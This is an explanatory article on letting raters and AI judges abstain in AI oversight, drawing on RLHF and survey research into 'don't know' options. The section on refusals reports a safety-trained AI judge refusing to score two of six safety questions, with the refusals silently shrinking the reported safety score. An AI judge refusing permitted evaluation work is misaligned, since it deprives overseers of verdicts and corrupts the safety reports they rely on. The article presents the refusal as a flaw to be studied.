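# Abstention in the oversight of AI: when raters, AI judges and debate judges should be able to decline a verdict

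## Oversight judgments and the different ways of not giving one

In the oversight of AI systems, a judge abstains when it explicitly declines to give a verdict on an item. The judge may be a person or an AI model. The item is usually a model's output, such as a reply, a summary or code, or an action the model proposes to take. Companies and researchers collect verdicts in bulk because no program can check the results of much of what language models do. They use the verdicts to train models, to rank them and to decide which outputs to let through.

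Judges usually work under forced choice, meaning they must pick a winner or answer yes or no for every item. Survey researchers have run experiments since the 1940s on what happens when people can choose a less committal answer. The same question arises again with AI judges, some of which can now answer that they cannot assess an item.

### From a verdict to a training signal

An oversight judgment is a verdict on an AI system's output or action that someone uses to train, evaluate, approve or block that system. Raters are people, usually paid, who make these judgments using written guidelines. AI judges are models that do the rater's job in place of a person or alongside one. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, call the use of AI judges the default way to evaluate generated text at scale. A debate judge, either a person or a model, decides between AI systems that argue opposite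 sides of a question.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks in which the judge grades a single output for a property such as helpfulness or toxicity from tasks in which it compares two outputs.

Take a comparison and follow it. A user asks a model whether two common medicines are safe together. The model writes two answers, A and B, and a rater prefers A. The record now holds the question, both answers and a mark for A. (When raters rank several answers at once, developers often cut the ranking down to one chosen and one rejected answer, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes.) Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict such marks. It gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. The standard formula, which appears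 for instance in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma(r(x, A) - r(x, B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point for A gives about 0.73. Training on the rater's mark widens A's lead. Developers then train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so the rater's preference shapes answers that no rater sees. Nobody can write down precisely what people want from a model's outputs, so developers use preference data as a proxy, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

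The same kind of verdict has other uses. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models, votes raise or lower the models' ratings, much as game results do in chess. In rubric grading, an AI judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted total becomes a benchmark score or a training reward. In content filtering, the verdict determines whether an output reaches anyone. A company can also hold back a model if too many verdicts on its safety tests are unfavorable.

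When a rater cannot say whether A or B is better, the pair may be dropped from the training data. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017), raters compared pairs of short film clips of a system's behaviour. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. An "equally good" pair went into the training data as an even split, which pulls the reward model's scores for the two clips together. A pair the rater could not compare was left out, so the reward model learned nothing from it.

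Other systems count a missing verdict as negative or as a tie, or escalate the item to another judge, usually a stronger or more expensive one. In *Autorubric*, the judge can return "cannot assess" on a criterion, and a setting chosen by the user (SKIP, ZERO, PARTIAL or FAIL) determines how this affects the score. SKIP leaves the criterion out of the total. If every criterion is skipped, the answer scores 0, the same as an answer that met none of them.

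How researchers handle ties, refusals and "insufficient information" answers changes the final numbers, but they seldom discuss it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) reviewed 24 papers on AI judges in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*. Some of the papers left these responses out, others counted them under a valid label, and almost none presented this as a decision.

### What counts as an abstention

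Chatbot researchers use "abstention" more broadly. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines it as the refusal to answer a query, and its examples include a flat refusal to help, several perspectives with no preference among them, and a cautious answer with a disclaimer. Oversight needs a narrower definition, because whoever uses the record has to know whether the judge reached a verdict. Six other responses are easy to confuse with an abstention.

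| Response | What the judge asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | No verdict on this item | "I can't tell which proof is correct" |
| Tie | The two outputs are equally good | Both answers name the right capital |
| Neutral midpoint | The output belongs in the middle of the scale | 3 out of 5 for helpfulness |
| Not applicable | The criterion has no bearing on the item | "Cites its sources correctly", for a poem |
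| Policy refusal | The judge will not handle this content | An AI judge declines to read a question about weapons |
| Silent skip | Nothing | The rater moves on to the next item |
| Request for more evidence | No verdict yet | A fact-checking model asks for another search |

The distinctions in the table are less clear in practice. If the two answers about medicines make the same points in a different order, a rater who has read both closely should record a tie. That tie is a verdict, and abstaining would lose it. But raters and models also use "tie" for other things. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of arena votes in which 30 to 40 percent were draws. Rating systems treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally able. When Tang and colleagues stopped updating the ratings after draws, predictions of later votes (draws included)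 improved by 1 to 3 percent in relative terms, while leaving out the same number of votes at random brought no such gain. Whether an arena vote is a draw depends mostly on the question. Draws were about a third more likely on questions that were very easy or highly objective, while the closeness of the two models' ratings hardly mattered.

AI judges differ widely in how often they call a tie. In the data behind *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people called a tie in 14 to 18 percent of comparisons between arguments. The small model Mistral-7B did so in up to 92 percent under one prompt, but this tendency reversed when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-4.1, acting as judge in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), called a tie on only about 4 percent of single-turn questions, although the label also had to cover pairs in which both answers were poor. Mistral-7B's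 92 percent rate looks more like a default answer than a finding about the arguments, though the counts alone are not enough to establish this.

Suppose instead that both answers are in Yoruba, which the rater can't read. A tie could be false, since one answer may be much better than the other, and it would pull their scores together for no reason. Picking the longer answer would add noise that looks like a real preference. The rater should abstain and, if possible, give the reason, so that someone can send the pair to a Yoruba reader. A skip with no reason is less useful because the record doesn't show whether the rater lacked the knowledge to judge the pair or didn't want to spend the time.

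Some employers do not even let raters skip tasks they lack the expertise to judge. Contract raters working on Google's Gemini model used to be instructed to skip tasks for which they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report that this had changed. The new instructions, which Android Authority also quoted, were not to skip such prompts and to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand".

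Questions with several defensible ratings are harder to classify. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on the cultural context, and a rater who sees both readings does not lack knowledge. Under forced choice, that rater must pick yes or no, and the other reading goes unrecorded. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with a format in which raters select every option they find reasonable, including both yes and no. A "Maybe" option serves the same purpose if raters are instructed to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. "Maybe" in this sense is a verdict, because the rater has found that the item supports both ratings. In a test with five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the usual forced-choice methods selected an AI judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one selected when multiple reasonable ratings counted.

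A similar case arises when experts compare options. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let an expert answer that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Two options may be incomparable because data is missing, the request is ambiguous or the expert is confused. They may also be incomparable because goals really conflict, as when one driving style is faster and another safer. Drago and colleagues point out that practical methods discard both kinds of sample, although the second shows exactly where the goals conflict. If a form has only one "can't compare" button, an expert's finding that goals conflict will be recorded in the same way as ignorance.

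### The hidden "don't know"

People who have no opinion can also choose the midpoint of a rating scale. *Middle alternatives revisited* examined what people mean when they choose "neither agree nor disagree" or a similar midpoint. In a 2008 British survey, interviewers asked each of about 3,100 people one question, on the performance of the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology for Britain, or genetically modified food. Anyone who chose the midpoint was then asked whether they had an opinion that was right in the middle or no opinion. Only 16, 13 and 25 percent on the three questions, respectively, said that their opinion was in the middle. Between 53 and 66 percent said that they had no opinion, and many of the rest turned out to have none when they explained their answer in their own words.

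The study calls these answers hidden "don't knows". Their share did not fall when the researchers printed "don't know" on the answer card for two of the questions, in a random half of a fresh sample. They were also more common among people who said they were interested in the subject. The study therefore attributes them to embarrassment at admitting ignorance rather than to satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable-looking answer to avoid the work of finding the right one.

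The researchers deliberately chose obscure subjects, so the shares would probably be lower on familiar ones, and nobody in the study was rating AI outputs. Still, the same doubt applies to a 3 out of 5 from a rater who has just read an answer about tax law, and adding a "can't tell" button may not remove it.

### Refusals that look like missing data

Unlike most raters, AI judges may refuse to give a verdict because their developers trained them to avoid certain content, which is often the content that most needs a safety verdict. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used an AI judge to score a Brazilian-Portuguese model. The judge refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the model answered. The judge's provider returned each refusal as a normal response rather than an error, so the software dropped the two items and calculated the safety score from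 the remaining four. This affected eight earlier project reports before Menezes and colleagues noticed the problem and corrected the reports. Initial experiments in *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safety in African languages, indicated that the safety-first design of many models can make them less suitable as judges, particularly in languages with little training data.

Such a refusal does not show whether the judge could have reached a verdict. If software records it as an abstention, the operator may conclude that the item was hard, even though the judge never assessed it.

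### Three reasons why a judge cannot tell

Honest abstentions have different causes, and how to resolve one depends on its cause. Sometimes the judge lacks knowledge, like the rater faced with Yoruba. Another judge can then settle the matter, so escalation makes sense.

When an item lacks the information needed to judge it, the right response is to request more evidence. For example, a judge who has not received the source document cannot say whether a summary of it is faithful, and passing the item to a more expensive judge does not help unless someone also supplies the document.

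The criterion can also be ambiguous. A judge may have to choose the more "helpful" answer under guidelines that don't specify whether a long, thorough answer is better than a short one. A second judge will then interpret "helpful" differently, and the disagreement will look like error, although only whoever wrote the guidelines can fix the ambiguity.

In *Agreement Metrics*, Rao and Callison-Burch remark that AI judges typically abstain because the submission lacks evidence, whereas human annotators do so because the criterion is ambiguous for the item, but they give no counts. If this holds generally, a person and an AI judge may both abstain on an item without agreeing about anything.

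### When the abstention is not the judge's own

A system can also record an abstention when its judge gave a verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) analysed the parts of an automated fact-checker, using 293 claims from three public datasets. The fact-checker consists of a search step, an AI judge with nine billion parameters and a set of validation rules. The judge reads up to eight passages and returns one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information. A program then checks the reply against the rules. It accepts "supported", for example, only if the judge has also marked at least one passage as supporting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or higher. If a reply fails a check, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information".

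"Not enough information" is the correct label for 72 of the 293 claims. In the main test, Pavlíček and colleagues let the system search only passages that the datasets' annotators had picked out, so the evidence was easy to find. The system still gave this label to 34 claims that the annotators had labelled as supported or refuted, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. According to the saved replies, the judge declined to decide in 15 of these 33 cases, and in the other 18 it decided but a validation rule overrode it.

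One of the 18 cases concerned the claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted and marked the right passage as refuting it, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. The program found no supporting passage, so it recorded an abstention. Five of the 18 cases followed this pattern, and in all five the judge's passage markings pointed to the correct label.

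Another eight came from a rule for claims about who said what, which applies when a sentence contains a word from a list of reporting verbs. It treated "35% of revenue goes to states" as a quotation because "states" can be a verb.

The judge's own 15 abstentions mostly seem to reflect a stricter standard of proof than the annotators applied. For instance, the judge would not rule out that a film was horror just because it was described as science fiction. Pavlíček and colleagues sorted the cases into these finer types afterwards, with help from an AI model, and call the sorting exploratory, but the split between 15 and 18 does not depend on it.

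A developer who saw only the final labels would conclude that the judge abstained too readily and might rewrite its instructions, which would do little for the 18. The rules lowered accuracy on the test's real-world claims from 71 percent to 65 percent. Across all 293 claims, they removed ten correct verdicts but also changed five wrong verdicts to a correct "not enough information".

The near-even split is specific to this system. Pavlíček and colleagues also gave ten judges identical sets of passages, under slightly different rules. Of the 476 abstentions on claims with a definite label, the rules caused only 85. Nobody had checked whether the passages were sufficient, so some of the 476 may have been right. But the rules overrode verdicts from all ten judges, and the only way to see these overrides is to save each verdict before applying the rules.

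### Coverage, selective accuracy and calibration

A single accuracy figure is not enough to describe a judge that can abstain. Suppose an AI judge receives 100 answers and gives a verdict on 80 of them, 72 of which are right. Its coverage, the share of answers on which it gives a verdict, is 80 percent. Its selective accuracy, the share of those verdicts that are right, is 72 out of 80, or 90 percent. If it had to judge the other 20 answers and got half of them right, its accuracy over all 100 would be 82 percent.

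The two figures should be reported together, because a judge can usually raise one by lowering the other. Suppose this judge is surest about 50 of its 80 verdicts and right on 48 of those. If it abstained on the rest, its selective accuracy would rise to 96 percent and its coverage would fall to 50 percent.

Calibration is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often it is right at that confidence. Suppose the judge states 96 percent confidence on those 50 verdicts and 90 percent on the remaining 30. It is well calibrated on the first group, where it is right 48 times out of 50 (96 percent), but overconfident on the second, where it is right 24 times out of 30 (80 percent). An operator who wants verdicts that are at least 85 percent reliable, and who tells the judge to abstain below that level of confidence, will still receive all 30 verdicts in the second group.

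## What a "no opinion" option does to survey answers

Letting a judge abstain raises selective accuracy only if the withheld verdicts would have been less accurate than the rest. Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether the same condition holds for people who choose "don't know" or "no opinion". Some think these people would otherwise have made up an answer, while others think many of them had an opinion but didn't make the effort to report it.

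### Two arguments about who takes the exit

The case for offering an exit goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who described an odd pattern in 1964. In a panel study, which interviews the same people several times, many individuals changed sides on political issues between interviews, yet the totals for and against barely moved. Converse concluded that many of the answers were non-attitudes. People with no opinion had picked a side more or less at random, and their changes cancelled out. The full argument for an exit has four premises:

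1. On many questions, some people have no opinion.
2. They feel they ought to answer anyway, because a survey that asks a question seems to expect an answer.
3. The answer they give is close to a coin flip.
4. If the form offers "don't know", these people choose it, and people with opinions mostly don't.

If all four hold, an exit removes noise and little else. (The same worry now extends to AI training data, where *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises it about raters' preferences.)

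The case against an exit comes from the psychologist Jon Krosnick, and it starts from the effort that answering takes. A respondent has to understand the question, search memory, form a judgment and fit that judgment to one of the options. Krosnick's argument then runs as follows:

1. People who are tired, unmotivated or out of their depth cut this work short. In other words, they satisfice.
2. "Don't know" is an easy way to do so, since it looks like an honest answer and requires almost none of the work.
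3. Many people who choose it would have reported a real opinion if the form had not offered it.

If this is right, an exit loses real answers and leaves the rest no better than before.

Both arguments can be partly true of the same survey, because some people may guess when there is no "no opinion" option, and others may use the option to avoid the effort of answering. The arguments make different predictions about which group mostly chooses it.

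| | If the exit mainly removes noise | If the exit mainly loses real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of the remaining answers over time | Rises | Stays the same |
| Who abstains | People who know little about the subject | People with little skill or motivation for the task |
| When they abstain | On obscure subjects | On tiring questions, late in the interview, when nobody is checking |
| Split between for and against | Moves away from 50–50 | Stays the same |
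| Confidence of those who answer | Rises | No clear reason to change |

Who abstains is a weak test of which side is right, because both sides expect more abstentions on difficult questions and from people who know less, as Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) point out in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*. Some abstentions fit neither account. Wetzelhütter (2020) cites an older list of reasons for abstaining in *Scale-Sensitive Response Behavior!?*, including mixed feelings, a neutral view on a form with no neutral answer, and uncertainty about what the scale points mean.

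### Krosnick's nine experiments

Many survey organizations leave out the "don't know" option, largely because of *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002). The paper analyses nine experiments in three household surveys from around 1990, conducted face to face or by telephone. Each experiment offered a no-opinion option to a randomly chosen subset of respondents.

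One of the surveys was a panel that began in 1989. When interviewers asked which party people identified with, 1.0 percent gave no answer if the question lacked a "no opinion" option, and 12.5 percent gave none if it included one. The two groups' answers were equally consistent from one interview to the next. If the extra 11.5 percent really had no party leaning, about as many people in the group without the option would have made up an answer, and that group's answers should have been less consistent.

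Krosnick and colleagues ran a simulation to check whether there would be enough made-up answers to affect that result. They took the data from people who were offered a "no opinion" option and replaced each abstention with a random answer, which is what Converse's argument says these people would have given under forced choice. The random answers lowered consistency, but the data from people who weren't offered the option showed no such loss.

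A made-up example shows how large an effect to look for. Suppose that people with an opinion on a yes-or-no question repeat their answer 90 percent of the time. If 12.5 percent of the group have no opinion and flip a coin at each interview, their answers match only half the time. The whole group's consistency then falls to 85 percent, a five-point drop that a large survey can detect.

Another of the surveys asked people to vote in a mock referendum on a program to prevent oil spills. The stated cost per household varied between respondents, which made it possible to check the quality of the answers without a second interview. Support should fall as the cost rises if people are voting on real preferences rather than at random. Votes were about as responsive to cost without the no-opinion option as with it.

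In this survey, people who voted by secret ballot chose the no-opinion option more often than people who told the interviewer their vote. Krosnick and colleagues attribute this to accountability, arguing that people work less hard when nobody will see the result. But secrecy also makes it less embarrassing to admit to having no opinion, so the finding could also support Converse's view.

The evidence from the third survey is harder to explain away. People chose the no-opinion option more often on questions late in the interview, and so did people who reported making little effort. The increase on late questions suggests that people were losing patience, since they wouldn't lose their opinions during an interview. The link with low effort is more ambiguous, because people may make little effort when the subject means nothing to them. The finding that the least educated respondents used the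 option most is ambiguous for the same reason.

The weak point in this evidence is that it doesn't show what people do when they can't answer a question. Almost every American adult can truthfully say which party, if any, they feel close to, so the jump from 1.0 to 12.5 percent shows that people will skip a question they can answer if the form makes it easy.

### The estate tax and other less familiar questions

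Elkjær and Wlezien ran a similar comparison online in late 2022, with 4,810 Americans from the panel company Prolific. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed each of eight policies, and told them at the start that they could skip questions. Half the sample also saw a "don't know" option below the two answers, while the other half could decline to answer only by skipping.

The half of respondents without a "no opinion" option left 10 of 19,240 questions blank, or 0.05 percent, while the half with the option gave no opinion 15 percent of the time. That rate varied widely by subject and was about 6 percent on the minimum wage, 20 percent on capital gains tax and 38.5 percent on the estate tax. Offering the option changed the most common answer on the estate tax to "don't know", where a majority had otherwise appeared to want the tax repealed.

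People who had the option and answered anyway were also surer of their answers, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and by 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien treat this as evidence against satisficing, which doesn't predict it. The evidence is suggestive rather than decisive, because people with weak but real opinions are less sure of them and more likely to choose "no opinion", so confidence among the rest would rise even if nobody had been guessing.

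The split between support and opposition moved by only about 1 point on average over the eight policies, and a shift of that size could be chance. At first sight this favours Krosnick, since coin flips should pull the split toward 50–50. However, the split is a blunt instrument. Let $p$ be the share in favour among people who answer when they have an exit, $d$ the share who take the exit, and $r$ the share of those abstainers who would otherwise have guessed at random. Assume that the other abstainers have opinions and divide in the same way as everybody else. Without the exit, the share in favour is then

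$$q = (1-d)\,p + d\left[\tfrac{r}{2} + (1-r)\,p\right] = p - d\,r\,(p - 0.5).$$

With round numbers close to those in the survey, $p = 0.68$ and $d = 0.15$, the split would move by just 2.7 points even if every abstainer would have guessed. A shift of 1 point corresponds to $r \approx 0.37$. On the same assumptions, Elkjær and Wlezien also estimate that 37 percent of the people who would have said "don't know" answered at random when they didn't have that option, and that the rest had a preference. So many people can be guessing even when the total barely moves, especially if opinion is nearly even to begin with.

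The 37 percent is an average over people who differ widely in political knowledge. The survey ended with five factual questions about politics. Among respondents who got at most one right, an estimated 73 percent of would-be abstainers guessed at random, compared with 4 percent among those who got four or five right. Both estimates assume that shirkers hold the same mix of opinions as people who answer, which nobody can check directly. If that assumption is roughly right, Krosnick's account fits nearly all of the best-informed would-be abstainers, while Converse's fits most of the least informed.

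Offering a "no opinion" option changed the answers of the least informed group, about 18 percent of the sample, most on the estate tax. This group split almost evenly without the option, but when it was offered, only 39 percent of those who answered wanted to keep the tax, a drop of 10 points. Their answers also shifted by 7 points on abortion and by nearly 6 on an infrastructure bill, while those of the best informed group hardly changed. The shifts on abortion and the infrastructure bill were large enough to reverse which group looked more supportive.

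These group results are less reliable than the overall rates. More than half of the least informed respondents abstained on the estate tax, so the 39 percent figure comes from only about 200 people. On three of the eight policies, the least informed did not move in the predicted direction.

One respondent answered "don't know" to a question about the estate tax, then met the same question a few pages later without that option. The respondent wrote to the researchers that the second answer was forced and that they should treat it as invalid.

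### Opinions about things that don't exist

When a survey asks about a real policy, an outsider can't tell whether a particular answer is made up, so some researchers ask about things they have invented. In earlier studies that asked about invented or very obscure topics, between 10 and about 70 percent of people gave an opinion.

Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, asked 1,288 people in Germany whether their opinion of each of 14 organizations, six of which did not exist, was mostly positive or mostly negative. Half the respondents saw a "don't know" option. The others could click "continue" without answering, but nothing on the screen indicated this.

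| Invented organization | Gave an opinion without the option | Gave an opinion with the option |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 86% | 63% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% |
| Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation | 40% | 7% |

Offering a "don't know" option removed a large share of the invented opinions, but not all. Well over half of the respondents still rated the Environmental Court when they could have chosen "don't know". The premise that people without an opinion will choose that option is therefore only partly true, and it fails most often when the name sounds like something they should recognize.

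Without the option, 69 percent viewed the Environmental Court positively and 17 percent negatively, so their answers weren't random. In an older American study by Schuman and Presser, about two thirds of those who gave an opinion also supported a fictitious "Agricultural Trade Act". Schuman and Presser thought that people had tried to work out what the act might be and then answered sensibly about that.

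Andersen and colleagues doubt that people try so hard. Answers took about three seconds on average, which leaves little time to work out what an unknown agency does, and faster answers were more likely to be invented opinions. In their view, people glance at a name, pick up a pleasant or unpleasant cue and click. The timing evidence has limits, because slow answers were rare and the likelihood of giving an opinion rose somewhat again among the slowest respondents.

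If so, guesses can shift a total in either direction instead of moving it toward 50–50. That could explain why the least informed Americans did not always move as Elkjær and Wlezien predicted. It also means the formula above can miss guessing entirely when the guessers lean the same way as everyone else.

Response times in the German survey also complicate Krosnick's account. In Krosnick's surveys, people who made little effort tended to abstain, but in the German survey, people who answered quickly tended to give an opinion, even when the "don't know" option was on the screen. A hurried person takes the easiest answer, which may be a verdict, so we can't tell how careful people were from the abstention rate alone.

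### What people know when they say "don't know"

Researchers can test whether people hide real answers behind "don't know" on factual questions by asking them to guess. Sturgis, Allum and Smith did this with questions about politics in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007), and people's best guesses were statistically no better than chance. Luskin and Bullock (2011), in *"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"*, also found no evidence of hidden knowledge in a randomized experiment with live interviews. Drawing on several such studies, *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* puts the share of people who know a fact but still mark "don't know" at roughly 3 percent.

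These experiments were a response to the political scientist Jeffery Mondak, who proposed that knowledge tests stop offering "don't know". Mondak was concerned that personality affected scores. If two people know equally little, the bolder one guesses, gets some answers right and looks better informed. Miller and Orr supported dropping the option after a web experiment in which people scored higher on political knowledge without it than with it, whether the instructions encouraged or discouraged its use.

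But lucky guesses alone will raise scores. Suppose 100 people face a question with four possible answers, and 40 of them know the right one. If the other 60 must guess, about 15 will be right, so the group scores 55. If all 60 say "don't know" instead, the score drops to 40, even though nobody has held back any knowledge. But accuracy among those who answer rises from 55 to 100 percent.

In experiments with more than 32,000 people in ten countries in 2021, Ghassim's *How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses* found that a "don't know" option lowered right answers as a share of all responses but raised them as a share of the answers people gave. In the terms used for judges, coverage fell and selective accuracy rose. People chose the option more often as questions became more demanding, and most often on questions of fact. Ghassim concludes that the option reduces guessing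 and cheating but leads to some satisficing.

People who depend on a reputation for accuracy behave differently. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's test on three online platforms. On two of them, "don't know" again hid no knowledge, but on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, it hid some. They attribute this to the attention checks and other quality controls that workers there are used to, from which they learn to avoid mistakes. The researcher then loses real answers because workers are cautious rather than lazy, a possibility that neither Converse nor Krosnick had in mind. This result is also the closest to the situation of a paid rater.

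Best-guess tests can't settle the question for opinions, because opinions have no correct answers to score guesses against. Someone may know no facts about a tax and still have a firm, stable view on whether the rich should pay more.

### Filter questions, explicit options and silent skips

How a survey lets people decline to answer also matters. A filter question first asks whether they have an opinion on the subject, and only those who say yes get the question itself. An explicit option lists "don't know" among the answers. A silent skip lets people move on without answering but doesn't invite them to.

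*Public opinion without opinions?* (Van de Maat, 2019) compared the formats in three Dutch internet panels. The table shows the average share of questions on which people used each way of not giving an opinion.

| Format | LISS panel | EenVandaag panel | Team Vier panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter question | Not compared | 5% | 18% |
| Explicit "don't know" | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| Silent skip | 1% | 1% | 2% |

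Silent skips consistently come last, but the order of the other two formats changes from panel to panel. Habit may be one reason, since EenVandaag normally shows its members a "don't know" option. People may also have noticed that they could say yes to the filter and still avoid the question. Only LISS, of the three panels, has a random sample of the population, so differences between the columns may simply reflect who joined.

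Among respondents who gave an opinion, van de Maat found that the distribution of opinions hardly differed between question formats, including forced choice. For example, the average position on European unification stayed between 4.1 and 4.8 on a seven-point scale across all formats and panels. Van de Maat infers that people who abstain would have divided roughly like everyone else. That is plausible for the subjects surveyed, which included euthanasia, immigration and income differences. But the distribution can stay stable even with a fair amount of guessing, and this comparison did not look separately at people who knew little.

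The other answer options also affect how many people choose "don't know". In the LISS panel, 11 or 12 percent chose it on statements with four degrees of agreement, compared with 2 to 10 percent on seven-point scales. A seven-point scale has a midpoint, which people without an opinion can choose instead.

Experiments by the Pew Research Center show the same movement in reverse. When an online survey asked Americans about India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, without a "don't know" or similar option, 34 percent had "some confidence" and 42 percent had "not too much". Adding "never heard of this person" cut these shares by 14 and 17 points, while the two strongest answers barely changed. In Australia, the share who rated Chinese universities "average" fell from 47 to 33 percent once "not sure" was available. It looks as if some people who chose middle answers didn't know, as in the British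 midpoint study, and said so when given the option. In Britain, though, printing "don't know" on the answer card had not helped. This may be because the British respondents were interviewed in person, while almost all of Pew's answered online.

Pew used to rely on respondents silently skipping questions in its international online surveys, but now leans toward an explicit "no opinion" option. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, between 1.3 and 2.9 percent of respondents left the questions blank, with little difference between countries. The share who chose "cannot assess" ranged from 6.6 percent in China to 28.5 percent in France. The blanks alone would have suggested that people in China and France had equally settled views.

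People who aren't offered a "don't know" option will still skip a question when they have nothing at all to go on. In the German survey of invented organizations, between 15 and 61 percent of the people without that option skipped the question, and the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation, whose name reveals nothing, got the most skips. If people have heard of the subject, as with the estate tax, they almost always pick a side.

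The share of people who say "don't know" to a survey question also indicates how confident the other respondents are in their answers. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (Graham, 2021) examined 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that this share explained about half of the variation in the others' confidence. A survey that makes abstaining difficult loses this information, and its answers look more certain than they are.

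### Which premise holds for which question

Krosnick's central premise holds for familiar matters of opinion, such as party identification or the minimum wage. Most people have something to report, and a "no opinion" option mainly attracts those who don't want to make the effort. A researcher who needs only the overall split can leave the option out.

Converse is closer to the truth about unfamiliar or technical policies, on which many people have no opinion but answer anyway. He understated the role of surface cues, which influence their answers at least as much as chance does. Forced choice therefore most distorts comparisons between well-informed and badly informed groups. The case for letting people decline to answer is even stronger on questions of fact, because people who say "don't know" and are then asked for their best guess show almost no knowledge, unless they have learned to fear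 mistakes.

Krosnick's findings about late questions and low effort apply to surveys on any subject. They are a reason to keep surveys short and to check whether abstentions rise toward the end. Low-effort abstentions would remain a problem even on a form where most abstentions were honest.

The two possible mistakes also have different remedies. Losing 15 percent of the answers widens a survey's margin of error by about 8 percent, and losing 38.5 percent widens it by about 28 percent. Recruiting more people can make up for this, as long as those who abstain hold similar views to those who answer. It won't correct errors from guessing, because the additional respondents will guess in the same way.

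## Should people who rate AI outputs be able to say "I can't tell"?

Unlike most survey respondents, people who rate AI outputs are doing a job. Many are paid per item, follow guidelines, judge hundreds of items in a row and get questions that have a right answer. These differences affect how often raters would use a "can't tell" button and how many sound verdicts a developer would lose by offering one.

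### How rating differs from answering a survey

Paying raters per item can encourage either needless abstention or guessing. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid Mechanical Turk workers one cent for each comparison of two answers. To earn $7.20 an hour, a worker would have to finish a comparison every five seconds, which is rarely enough time to read both answers. If "can't tell" also earns a cent, workers can choose it without reading anything, and if it earns nothing, they will guess. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (Ding and Zhou, 2016) warns of both problems, which better payment rules can reduce.

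The researchers admitted only workers whose earlier employers had approved at least 95 percent of their work. Brown and Pope's results from the same marketplace suggest that people with such a record to protect may abstain even when they probably know the answer. But if an employer treats an abstention as a failed task, the same people have a reason to guess.

Guidelines mostly make abstaining less necessary. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the researchers told raters to prefer the clip in which a simulated hopping robot moved further to the right, or the one in which it was higher if the distances were roughly equal. Raters had to play a video game for five minutes before rating clips of it. Under the guidelines, raters could click "can't tell" whenever a robot clip was hard to evaluate, but the researchers asked them to "try to minimize" doing so for games.

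Long sessions probably increase low-effort abstentions. Raters in that study compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, spending three to five seconds on each, and Krosnick found that people abstain more as they tire. But an employer can check raters in ways that a pollster can't check respondents, by repeating items, mixing in some with known answers and seeing whether abstentions rise during a shift.

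The case for a "can't tell" button is stronger when questions have a right answer. People who say "don't know" to factual survey questions rarely know the answer, so a developer would probably lose little by letting raters abstain on such questions. However, raters can often look up what they don't know. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, encouraged their raters to search the internet, though not to use language models. When raters can search, "can't tell" may only mean that they haven't checked, so developers should ask them to search first.

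### How stable raters' verdicts are

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes among raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on raters' preferences. Their position paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, divides raters' responses into four types.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
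| Non-attitude | No preference at all | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeats the question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, possibly still unsettled | A reply that agrees with a political statement | 63, 85 |

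Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. A rater judges the same item again later, the same content in different words, the same two answers in reverse order, or different items that involve the same value. None of the tests would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" when the guidelines mean "informative".

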